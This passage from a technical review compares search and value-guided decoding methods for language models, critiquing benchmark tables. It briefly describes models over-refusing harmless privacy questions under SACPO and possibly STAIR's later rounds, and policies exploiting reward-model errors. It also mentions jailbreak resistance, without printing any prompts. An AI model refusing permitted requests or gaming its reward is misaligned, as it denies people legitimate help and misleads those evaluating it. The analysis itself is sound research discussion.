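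The value function can either reweight each token or choose between blocks of tokens. To choose between blocks, the policy writes $K$ continuations of up to 32 tokens and the program keeps the one with the highest value. When the goal was longer replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as picking the best of 50 complete replies. However, length can be measured exactly, so this test avoids the problems of a learned reward.

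The results were weaker on helpful and harmless dialogue, where a larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies. Reweighting single tokens helped little. Choosing between blocks helped substantially but didn't match best-of-$K$ on complete replies, and smaller blocks generally did worse. The value functions picked the reply that people had preferred in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues think noisy training data is the likely reason. A value function this inaccurate can probably rank blocks more easily than single tokens.

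They also applied block selection to a policy already trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With four candidates each, block selection and best-of-$K$ did about equally well on dialogue, but block selection lets the program show the user the first block before writing the rest. Without retraining, the value function also worked on other, larger PaLM 2 models, where it did about as well as best-of-$K$.

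#### Value Augmented Sampling

Han and colleagues tested VAS with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. In their summarization tests, GPT-4 compared summaries on whether the source supports them, whether they cover the main ideas, and whether they are concise. The table gives the average share of comparisons that VAS won.

| VAS compared with | VAS wins |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy without steering | 75.0% |
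| PPO | 60.1% |
| FUDGE, an earlier method that steers with a classifier | 59.7% |
| PPO-MCTS | 57.0% |
| Best of 128 samples | 49.1% |

VAS matched the best of 128 samples with less than a sixth of the arithmetic, by the VAS paper's estimate. In the paper's comparison, PPO-MCTS ran 11 simulations per token so that it would use about as much computation as VAS. If all the models are the same size, that is 22 passes per token for PPO-MCTS and 21 for VAS. The result suggests that a tree isn't always the best use of limited computation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree because the value functions also differed. VAS's learned from a frozen policy, while PPO-MCTS used one trained alongside a changing policy.

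On chat dialogue, VAS beat DPO in 55% of comparisons and performed about as well as picking the best of 128 samples. PPO did badly there even after the researchers tried three codebases and more than 20 settings, so beating PPO on this task is weak evidence for VAS.

A more accurate value function produced text that the reward model scored higher. Training it on 96,000 examples instead of 32,000 cut its squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the average reward from 0.29 to 0.41. A smaller value model still helped. When one with 1 billion parameters steered the 7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones 68% of the time.

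Because these methods don't need access to the policy's weights, they also work with models available only through an API. Han and colleagues combined the five most probable next tokens that OpenAI's API returns for GPT-3.5 with a value model trained on whether calls to a home-search tool had succeeded. With one example in the prompt, this raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%.

A developer can also change the steering strength for each request, or combine several rewards by adding their value functions. Adding is exact for ordinary values, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but not for soft values, which contain a logarithm. *MAVIS* trains one value model per goal and combines them during generation.

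### PPO-MCTS on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested on four tasks whether tree search could improve a policy that PPO had already trained for the same reward. In the first two, GPT-2 Large continues a prompt by up to 20 tokens. One task calls for the opposite sentiment to the prompt's, and the other for as little toxic language as possible. In the third, a model called Rainier writes background knowledge to help another model answer a commonsense question. The fourth is dialogue with a helpful and harmless chatbot based on LLaMA-7B.

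| Task | Measure | PPO | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Continuations on target | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Negative sentiment | Continuations on target | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Toxicity | Average of the worst score in 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Background knowledge | Answers correct, average of five test sets | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Chatbot | Average reward | 1.718 | 1.753 |

The gains are large for sentiment and toxicity and very small for the other two tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the third result as a 12% increase in usefulness, because the knowledge raised accuracy by 4.04 points with the search and 3.62 without it. The difference is about one more correct answer per 240 questions.

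Part of the improvement may come from removing randomness rather than from the search. Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws tokens at random, for PPO alone, whereas PPO-MCTS always took the most visited token on the chatbot task. Greedy decoding might have raised PPO's reward as well. On the positive-sentiment task, a search with one simulation and one branch, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, had a 64.1% success rate, so greedy decoding would have accounted for a good part of the gain. More simulations and branches raised the success rate to 73.1% with 5 of each, 82.9% with 20 and 86.7% with 50.

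Further tests on the positive-sentiment task compared the search with other ways of raising the reward. The perplexity figures come from GPT-2 XL, and lower values should mean more fluent text.

| Method | On target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large before PPO | 22.6% | 3.50 |
| PPO | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| PPO, best of 50 by value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| PPO, best of 50 by reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
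| PPO, tokens sampled by value alone | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| PPO with 5 times the training steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO with 10 times the training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO-MCTS with 5 times the training steps | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The main comparison is unfair to best-of-N because the value model ranked the samples. PPO doesn't train the value model to score finished texts, and its ranking was no better than picking at random. When the reward model ranked the samples instead, best-of-50 gained 20 points but still fell well short of the search. This suggests that for many prompts the search found positive continuations that 50 ordinary samples missed. The search's flattened priors, which let it try less probable tokens, may have helped.

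Longer PPO training reached nearly the same success rate as the search. Its text was somewhat less fluent, as measured by perplexity, but generating it took one pass per token instead of up to 100. For a model that serves many users, longer training would usually take less compute overall. Adding search to the longer-trained policy raised its success rate by another 21 points.

To test whether the tree was necessary, Liu and colleagues kept the policy's 10 most probable tokens and sampled among them by value alone. This did much worse than the search, and on the chatbot task its average reward was 0.89, about half of PPO's without steering. But this baseline ignores how probable the 10 tokens are relative to one another. In the three-token example, leaving out the starting probabilities would raise C's share from 2% to 7%, and a text with many such choices soon contains unlikely words. The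 test therefore shows that the policy's probabilities matter, but not how well the full reweighting rule would have done with the same value model.

### A deeper token tree with a small model

Feng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with TS-LLM on a much smaller policy, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The tree had up to 50 tokens at each node and a depth of 64. A fixed public reward model, trained on several sets of human preferences, scored the replies to 3,000 test prompts. For each method, the table shows the highest reward among its replies to each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

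| Method | Replies | Highest reward | Policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0.39 | 58 |
| Sampling | 1 | −0.16 | 58 |
| Sampling | 50 | 2.41 | 2,900 |
| Highest value at each token | 1 | −1.30 | 62 |
| Value-guided beam search | 50 | −0.81 | 3,100 |
| MCTS, backup from finished texts only | 50 | 0.98 | 2,800 |
| MCTS-α | 1 | 2.22 | 186 |
| MCTS-α | 20 | 3.31 | 3,100 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 50 | 2.75 | 1,300 |

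With a single reply, MCTS-α came close to the best of 50 samples, and with 20 replies it did clearly better for about the same number of passes. The saving is smaller than it looks, because the pass counts seem to leave out the value model. Choosing the highest-value token at each step takes up to 50 value predictions but is counted as about one pass. If MCTS-α also scores 50 candidates whenever it expands a node, its 186 passes come with about 9,300 value predictions. A network shared with the language model could make these predictions quickly, but a separate one without caching might use up the whole saving.

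The same value function that helped MCTS-α made the text worse than plain decoding when the program simply chose, at each step, whichever of 50 tokens had the highest predicted value. The highest of that many predictions is usually too high. Many of the 50 tokens are also improbable continuations, which were rare in the value function's training data because the policy seldom generates them. One bad choice takes the text further from that data, where the next predictions are probably even less reliable. A wider beam doesn't fix this because it ranks texts by the same predictions. Even the best of 50 beam results scored below a single ordinary sample.

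Look-ahead can reveal such a mistake before the search commits to it, because poor continuations lower the token's average value. The timing of the backup also matters. The version of MCTS that backs up only from finished texts also starts at −1.30, because its first reply follows the highest values. It improves with more replies but never catches up with MCTS-α, which updates its estimates before choosing each token.

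The policy's probabilities probably also account for part of the difference. With only 10 simulations per token, these probabilities largely determine which tokens MCTS-α can choose. Feng and colleagues didn't test the reweighting rule, which uses the probabilities without looking ahead, so the benefit of the tree alone is uncertain. The collapse fits what Liu and colleagues found when they sampled by value alone.

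### Higher rewards and better text

A higher score from a reward model may reflect the model's mistakes, as the over-optimization studies and some of the steered text show. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks which careers the user would be good at. The reply chosen by highest value begins "Some careers great careers to do professionally are entrepreneur in healthcare policy", yet it scored higher (−2.03) than the readable reply from greedy decoding (−2.63). MCTS-α's reply was readable and scored higher than both (−1.67). Feng and colleagues had no human evaluation for this task, so it is not known how much of the average gain from 0.39 to 2.22 people would notice.

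Han and colleagues found a clearer case in summarization, where PPO reached a higher reward for conciseness than VAS, but GPT-4 judged its summaries to be worse. VAS seems to have been less prone to this mismatch, perhaps because it adjusts the probabilities of a frozen model and scores only tokens that are already likely under that model. In Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue tests, steering toward helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. When the researchers added a reward for brevity to keep the length unchanged, the judge preferred the steered replies less often, so some of the original gain may have come from length. In both studies the judge was a language model, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

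Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare texts from PPO-MCTS with samples from PPO. Each entry lists the percentage of votes for PPO-MCTS, then the percentage for PPO. The remaining votes were ties.

| Task | Closer to the goal | More fluent | More relevant to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 49 to 27 | 50 to 37 | 37 to 44 |
| Negative sentiment | 47 to 29 | 34 to 44 | 30 to 50 |
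| Lower toxicity | 27 to 19 | 43 to 43 | 45 to 37 |

People noticed the change in sentiment, so the higher success rate wasn't just an automatic classifier error. But they found the steered continuations less relevant to the prompt and, for negative sentiment, also less fluent, although perplexity had improved from 3.57 to 3.44. Some loss of relevance is expected when the task is to reverse the prompt's sentiment. The toxicity result comes from 200 pairs of texts with three votes on each, so a lead of 8 points is only moderate evidence.

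On the chatbot task, which is closest to how people use language models, PPO-MCTS had a human win rate 5 points higher than PPO's. Its reward was also only slightly higher, by 0.036. Under the usual preference rule, that difference means people should choose the better reply 50.9% of the time, a margin of about 2 points. Reliably distinguishing a 5-point margin from chance would take around 1,500 comparisons, not counting ties. Even if the margin is real, it is a modest gain for 20 simulations per token, and some of it may come from replacing random sampling with a fixed choice.

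## Training a model on the results of its own searches

A developer who steers a model with search must run the search again for every reply. Alternatively, the developer can search for answers to a set of training prompts and then train the policy to write such answers in a single pass. This is called distillation, and AlphaZero's training depends on it.

Feng and colleagues describe the process for language models as a cycle. The program searches for answers to the training prompts, using the current policy and value function. The policy then learns to imitate the best answers, while the value function and the outcome reward model (ORM) learn from all of them, including the failures. The updated models guide the next search.

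### Why this is policy iteration

Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, alternates between estimating the value of each state under the current policy (policy evaluation) and changing the policy to favor actions that lead to higher values (policy improvement). With exact values, the new policy is never worse than the old one. When a language model is trained on the results of its own searches, search looks for better outputs than the model produces alone, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them. Retraining the value function is the evaluation step. Because both the values and the imitation are inexact, a round of training may not improve the model.

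The earlier search example shows how a round can work. The policy picks tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If its chances of success after each token are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, it succeeds 31% of the time. After four simulations, sampling from the visit counts picks A 25% of the time and B 75%. A policy that learned to match these frequencies would succeed 50% of the time, provided it still completed the text as before. The value function would still estimate about 0.3 for the prompt, so it would need retraining before the next search.

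### Visit counts or successful texts

The policy term of AlphaZero's loss trains the policy to match the search's visit counts. At a state $s$, it is

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where the sum runs over all the moves. TS-LLM instead uses ordinary fine-tuning on finished texts:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

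Here $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains only the successful texts from the search. The value function and ORM keep the squared-error loss they had before.

The two policy losses are more alike than they look. When TS-LLM gathers training data, it picks each step at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. Averaged over many texts generated this way, the second loss would equal the first at the states the texts pass through. In practice the losses differ because Feng and colleagues remove duplicates, so a text the search finds ten times counts only once, and they discard the failures.

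Discarding failed samples improves the policy even without a search. In the example, 58% of the successful ordinary samples begin with B, 39% with A and 3% with C. A policy that imitated them would succeed 43% of the time, up from 31%. This method, called rejection sampling, is the natural baseline for judging what search adds to training. Sampling from the visit counts and then discarding the failures would raise the success rate to 56%.

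Liu and colleagues suggest training on search results as future work for PPO-MCTS, but they see two difficulties. Building a tree takes more computation than the plain rollouts PPO learns from. Visit counts may also mean little when there are so many possible tokens. A search with 50 simulations can visit at most 50 of the tens of thousands of tokens at each position. Training on the counts would push the probability of every other token toward zero, even though the search produced no evidence against them.

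Token C in the example has no visits, so once the model is trained on the counts, later searches would hardly ever try it. This is much less of a problem for AlphaZero, because it runs 800 simulations for a chess position that typically has a few dozen legal moves. The exact solution that Grill and colleagues derived would help somewhat, since it leaves some probability on every branch in the tree, but it doesn't cover tokens outside the tree. If the moves are sentences, no program can list them all, and imitating whole texts is simpler.

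### One round on GSM8K

Feng and colleagues ran one round of the cycle on GSM8K and one on their preference task. For GSM8K, MCTS-α produced 12 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems. After removing duplicates, they had 78,700 solutions, of which 73% were correct. They added the correct ones to the original training set, which gave 64,100 distinct solutions, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of LLaMA2-7B on them.

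The next table covers both tasks. The GSM8K column gives percent accuracy on the test problems, and the preference column gives the average reward.

| Policy | Value function and ORM | GSM8K | Preference task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, greedy decoding | – | 41.4 | 0.39 |
| Rejection sampling, greedy decoding | – | 47.5 | 1.16 |
| PPO, greedy decoding | – | – | 2.53 |
| New, greedy decoding | – | 47.9 | 1.87 |
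| Old, with MCTS-α | Old | 51.9 | 2.22 |
| Old, with MCTS-α | New | 53.2 | 2.48 |
| New, with MCTS-α | Old | 54.1 | 2.53 |
| New, with MCTS-α | New | 56.5 | 2.67 |

Search had raised the old policy's accuracy on GSM8K by 10.5 points. After training on the search results, the new policy scored 6.5 points higher than the old one without any search. But training on solutions from rejection sampling, with 100 samples per problem, did almost as well. The difference of 0.4 points is about five of the 1,300 test problems and could easily be due to chance. On this task, the benefit seems to come from training on more correct solutions, whether or not a search found them.

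Search may still be a more efficient way to collect those solutions. On the test problems, ten searches of the same tree generated about 3,400 tokens, while 100 ordinary samples took about 10,000. But each token takes longer in a search, and Feng and colleagues don't report how long it took to collect either training set.

### One round with a preference reward

On the preference task, MCTS-α generated ten replies to each training prompt, and the policy learned from the five with the highest rewards. Search had a clearer advantage here. With greedy decoding, the new policy's reward was 1.87, compared with 1.16 for rejection sampling.

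The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper describes the baseline in two ways. In one description, the policy learned from the best 5 of 10 samples, and in the other, from the best 5 of 50. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the results on the test prompts imply an average reward of about 0.7 for the best 5 of 10 samples, 1.8 for the best 5 of 50, and 2.3 for the best 5 of 10 search replies. Search therefore probably supplied better training texts in either case, but by a much larger margin if the baseline used only ten samples.

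PPO reached a greedy reward of 2.53, well above the new policy's 1.87. Feng and colleagues gave PPO 20 replies per prompt in total, so that it would generate about as many tokens as MCTS-α. But PPO updates its policy many times during training and generates new replies with each version, while TS-LLM's policy learned in a single round from replies the old models had produced. The comparison therefore doesn't show how TS-LLM would do after several rounds.

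PPO gave a higher reward with plain decoding for a similar number of training tokens, which still matters to a developer choosing between the two. The new policy with search scored slightly higher than PPO with plain decoding, at 2.67, but needs a search for every reply. Feng and colleagues didn't report results for PPO's policy with search, a combination that Liu and colleagues had found to work well on sentiment.

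One round is also too few to tell whether the gains would continue. A second round would have a smaller improvement from search to train on, at least on the preference task. Search with the old models raised the old policy's reward by 1.83, while search with the new models raised the new policy's by only 0.80. On GSM8K, the benefit of search fell only from 10.5 to 8.6 points. The reported error bars come from repeating the search with three random seeds, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

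### Retraining the value function

Feng and colleagues compared two ways of updating the value function and ORM on GSM8K. In the first, they started again from untrained value weights and trained on a mixture of old samples and new search results, 359,000 solutions in all. In the second, they continued training the old models on the 78,700 search results alone, which is closer to usual practice in reinforcement learning. The table gives MCTS-α's accuracy.

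| Value function and ORM | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 51.9 ± 0.6 | 54.1 ± 0.9 |
| Old, trained further on new data only | 52.0 ± 0.5 | 55.2 ± 1.2 |
| Trained from the start on mixed data | 53.2 ± 0.3 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |

Training on only the new data made no difference with the old policy, and the gain with the new policy is within the variation between runs. Training on the mixed data gave better results with both policies. But the two approaches also differ in their starting weights and amount of data, and TS-LLM's value function had already benefited from more data in earlier tests. The mixture may also help because search results contain relatively few failures, and a value function needs examples of failures to recognize them.

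Some of the improvement over the old value function could come from longer training. Feng and colleagues trained the old one for one pass over its GSM8K data and the new one for three passes over its own. They kept the number of solutions per problem about the same, but they didn't report results for the old one trained for three passes.

Training on search data also changes what the value function predicts, because the policy succeeds more often with the help of MCTS-α than alone. In the three-token example, the prompt has a value of 0.31 under the policy and 0.50 under the search. A mixture of 39 ordinary samples and 12 search results would train the value function to predict the average, about 0.35. That prediction no longer describes any single policy, but this may not matter for guiding a search, since the search will also choose the later steps.

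### AlphaLLM

Two systems from 2024 ran the cycle more than once. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes Tencent's AlphaLLM. To avoid running out of training prompts, AlphaLLM generates new mathematics problems from existing ones. It then searches for solutions and fine-tunes the policy on those that score best.

Its search varies the number of continuations at each point in the text. If the continuations tried so far have about the same value as the text itself, trying more would gain little, so the program moves on. If their values differ a lot from the text's, it samples more. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.5% to 84.9%. The program also merges continuations that are nearly identical.

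To evaluate a text, AlphaLLM adds the scores of a value function, a process reward model and an outcome reward model (ORM). The ORM can only score complete solutions, so a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics quickly completes the text several times. On MATH, the ORM can also run a program to check calculations.

Tian and colleagues ran two rounds on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B, using 6,400 and then 7,900 generated problems. On MATH, they ran a single round with WizardMath-70B and 5,900 problems because they lacked the compute for a second. The table shows accuracy in percent.

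| Decoding | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 57.8 | 73.7 | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| Search | 88.9 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 51.0 |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 57.8% to 92.0% on GSM8K, but this compares greedy decoding before training with search after it. Search alone provided most of that improvement. Training added 15.9 points to greedy decoding and 3.1 points to search. On MATH, training added 2.9 points to greedy decoding and 2.3 to search, so the policy learned only about a tenth of what search could add. This small gain is less surprising given that the search used a calculator and a second language model, which the policy lacks when it answers alone.

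Fine-tuning the same model on 7,500 human-written solutions reached 69.3% on GSM8K, so any training on solutions of this kind might have produced a good part of AlphaLLM's gain with greedy decoding. AlphaLLM still did better without those written solutions, using only the final answers to train its scorers. Policies that Tian and colleagues trained on ordinary samples ranked by the ORM also improved, but less than those trained on search results.

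AlphaLLM's algorithm updates only the policy. The scorers are still the ones trained on the original policy's solutions, so AlphaLLM repeats the improvement step of policy iteration but not the evaluation step.

### ReST-MCTS\*

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, retrain both models in every round. Their value model predicts a different quantity from TS-LLM's. It combines whether a step is right with how much of the solution is finished:

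$$v_k=\max\!\left(0,\ v_{k-1}+\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k)\right),\qquad v_0=0$$

Here $r_k$ is 0 if step $k$ can still lead to a correct answer in the search tree and 1 if it can't, and $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed. In a correct four-step solution, the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the second step is wrong, $m_k$ stays at 3 and the value drops from 0.25 to about 0.06. A first step that almost guarantees success still gets only 0.25, whereas an ordinary value function would put it near the maximum.

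After each search, the program compares the finished solutions with the known answers. The correct solutions become training data for the policy, and the steps on or near a correct path become training data for the value model. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds with three policies, using the same mostly mathematical questions both times. They tested the policies without search on MATH and two multiple-choice exams, GPQA Diamond and C-Eval Hard. The table gives percent accuracy.

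| Policy | MATH: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average of three tests: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 29.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 22.3 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 35.9 |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that all three policies keep improving holds for the average scores but not for MATH, the test closest to the training questions, where two of the three ended below where they started. Even LLaMA's large gain in the first round is hard to attribute to search, because adding a few worked examples to the prompt had already raised the untrained model to 30.0%.

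The multiple-choice exams don't make up for this. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and most of the scores are close to that. Mistral's average rose because its C-Eval Hard score went from 9.9% to 26.3%. Because 9.9% is so far below guessing, it suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, and that training mainly fixed this.

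ReST-EM, which repeatedly trains on correct ordinary samples, is the closest comparison to a rejection-sampling baseline. After two rounds on MATH, ReST-MCTS\* scored 0.8 points higher than ReST-EM with LLaMA and 0.5 higher with Mistral, but 2.0 lower with SciGLM. Mistral also lost accuracy on MATH with ReST-EM, so the decline isn't specific to training on search results. One possible cause is that each round continues from the previous policy and trains on solutions to the same questions, while TS-LLM starts again from the base model and keeps the original solutions in the training mixture.

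There is stronger evidence that search itself improves. With the models from the first round, search on MATH didn't consistently beat a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. After further training, search beat the vote at nearly every token budget and reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for the vote. The new value model probably contributed, since the policies improved little on MATH, but the test changed the policy and the value model together.

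### When the reward can be wrong

The multi-round results come from mathematics and science, where an answer key can be used to correct the models. Tian and colleagues chose mathematics because success is easy to define there, and Zhang and colleagues list dialogue among the tasks they had not yet tested. AlphaLLM used a learned ORM to select solutions to its generated problems, but that ORM was trained on answers known to be right or wrong.

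With a preference reward, each repetition of the cycle again favors texts that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose each round trains the policy to match the best of 10 samples exactly. The best of 10 samples from the new policy is then equivalent to the best of 100 from the original one, and a third round raises this to the best of 1,000. In the earlier example, where one text in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, the policy would write that text 63% of the time after the third round, even without search, and the retrained value function would give high values to the text's opening words.

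New human judgements between rounds could correct the reward model before this happens, and a KL penalty, which TS-LLM's imitation loss lacks, could slow the change in the policy. In TS-LLM's single round on the preference task, the same reward model selected the training texts and scored the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have appeared better.

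## Building preference data from search trees

Training on comparisons uses both successful and failed branches, while imitating only successful searches leaves the failed ones unused. Two branches below the same node share the prompt and all the earlier text, so a gap between their values must come from the next step or from what the policy tends to write after it. In the earlier search example, token B had a mean value of 0.6 and token A had 0.2, which gives the pair "B is better than A at this node". Token C had no visits, so the search provides no evidence about it.

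Two independently sampled answers give a less precise comparison than sibling branches of a search tree. A right answer and a wrong one may differ in every sentence, so their rewards don't show which difference mattered.

### Direct preference optimization

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective as RLHF. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

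$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Since the preference rule depends only on the difference between two rewards, the constant cancels. A policy can therefore learn from a preferred answer and a rejected one without a separate reward model. Let $\rho_w$ be the preferred answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

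$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)$$

For a pair of steps, $x$ is the prompt plus the text they share. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, and the preferred token B starts with probability 0.3 and the rejected token A with 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If training raises B's probability to 0.6 and lowers A's to 0.3, the expression in brackets is $0.5\,(\log 2-\log 0.5)\approx0.69$ and the loss falls to 0.41.

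The loss would also be 0.41 if B fell to 0.15 and A to 0.075, because only the relative change counts. The remaining probability would go to tokens that don't appear in the pair, which could be worse than either.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO needs no sampling during training, which makes it much simpler to run.

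### Step-level pairs for reasoning

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, used DPO to train a policy on preference pairs from its own tree searches. They started with Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. In each round, the current policy built a tree of reasoning steps for each prompt in a batch, using PUCT to choose branches. DPO then updated the policy for the next round.

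The search uses no trained value model. Each simulation continues to the end of an answer, which scores +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The program adds a self-evaluation score, which is the probability the policy gives to the option that means "correct" when prompted to judge the text so far, and backs up these scores through the tree. At each depth, it pairs the highest-valued and lowest-valued children of one node, so a tree eight steps deep gives eight preference pairs.

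Because the values are noisy, Xie and colleagues soften the labels according to the visit counts $N_w$ and $N_l$ of the two steps:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}$$

Here $\beta h$ is the expression in brackets in the DPO loss. With three visits to B and one to A, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the loss is lowest when the policy implies a 75% preference for B. The ordinary DPO loss would keep falling as the gap grows. But if the higher-valued step has fewer visits, $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 and the loss favors the lower-valued step. This could happen when the search finds a good branch late.

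The table shows percent accuracy. "Online" means each round's data came from the latest policy, and "offline" means all the data came from the original policy.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 |
| Whole-answer pairs, online | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Step pairs, offline | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
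| Step pairs, online | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 |
| Step pairs, online, with reference solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – | – |
| Trained to answer without reasoning | – | – | 73.9 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

The paper's headline results, 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, come from the version that also used reference solutions during the search. Without them, online step pairs beat offline ones by only 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. The gaps are larger on ARC-Challenge (science exams) and CommonsenseQA. But on the commonsense tasks the offline version used 19% of the training data and the online version used 48%, so part of the online version's advantage may come from more data.

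Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer online data. If the original policy almost never writes a particular bad answer, that answer won't appear in any offline pair, and training may raise its probability unnoticed. An online method will sample the answer once it becomes likely, and can then reject it. Their proof that this leads to the best answer requires more rounds than there are bad answers, which is impossible in practice for free text. Another problem was that accuracy rose and fell in cycles during online training.

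Training on longer reasoning sometimes made answers worse. Asked what increases in the atmosphere as rainforest disappears, the starting model correctly answered carbon. The trained model answered oxygen, reasoning that more carbon would help plants grow and so produce more oxygen.

### Safety training from a search

With a different reward, the same method can produce safety training data. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted models to examine a request for risks before answering, because models trained to refuse harmful requests immediately often fail against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise the harmful request.

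They first had GPT-4o write step-by-step answers to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half of them safety-related, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B on the results. Each model then searched over reasoning steps and rated its own finished answers for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, both from −1 to 1. The reward combines the two ratings:

$$R=S\cdot H+2S=S\,(H+2)$$

Since $H+2$ is always positive, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one:

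| Answer | $H$ | $S$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but unhelpful | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful but vague | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful and detailed | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The unhelpful safe answer and the detailed harmful one would both score zero if the two ratings were simply added. *VisuoAlign* (2025) searches for safe training data for models that take images as well as text. It uses a weighted sum of safety and task scores, so its results depend on choosing suitable weights.

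STAIR's guarantee applies to finished answers and may not hold for steps. If a step's value is the average reward over its rollouts, a step that leads to a reward of 3 nine times in ten and −3 one time in ten has a value of 2.4. It would rank above a step that always leads to a safe, moderately helpful answer with a reward of 2.

The program pairs steps that follow the same text and keeps a pair only if the gap in value is large enough and the preferred step is good enough. Each of the three rounds of search and DPO used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the last two rounds added some jailbreak prompts. In the table, StrongReject is a score from 0 to 1 for resisting two kinds of jailbreak, WildChat is the share of highly toxic prompts refused, and AlpacaEval is the win rate against GPT-4. SACPO is an earlier method that uses two stages of DPO to balance safety and helpfulness.

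| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama, ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama, SACPO | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama, STAIR before search | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| Llama, STAIR after three rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, original | 0.38 | 47.5% | 20.1% | 87.5% |
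| Qwen, STAIR before search | 0.74 | 62.6% | 20.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen, STAIR after three rounds | 0.85 | 80.6% | 26.3% | 85.8% |

Ordinary DPO made Llama safer but much less helpful, while STAIR improved both safety and helpfulness. A large part of the safety gain came from GPT-4o's worked answers, especially for Qwen. The search rounds then raised the StrongReject score by 0.23 for Llama and 0.11 for Qwen.

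Some scores fell. Qwen ended 1.7 points below its original GSM8K score, although the initial fine-tuning caused the drop and the search rounds recovered some of it. On InfoFlow, a test of privacy judgement, Qwen fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round and Llama from 0.77 to 0.74, though both stayed above their original scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute a much larger drop under SACPO to refusals of harmless privacy questions, and the later rounds of STAIR may have begun to cause the same problem.

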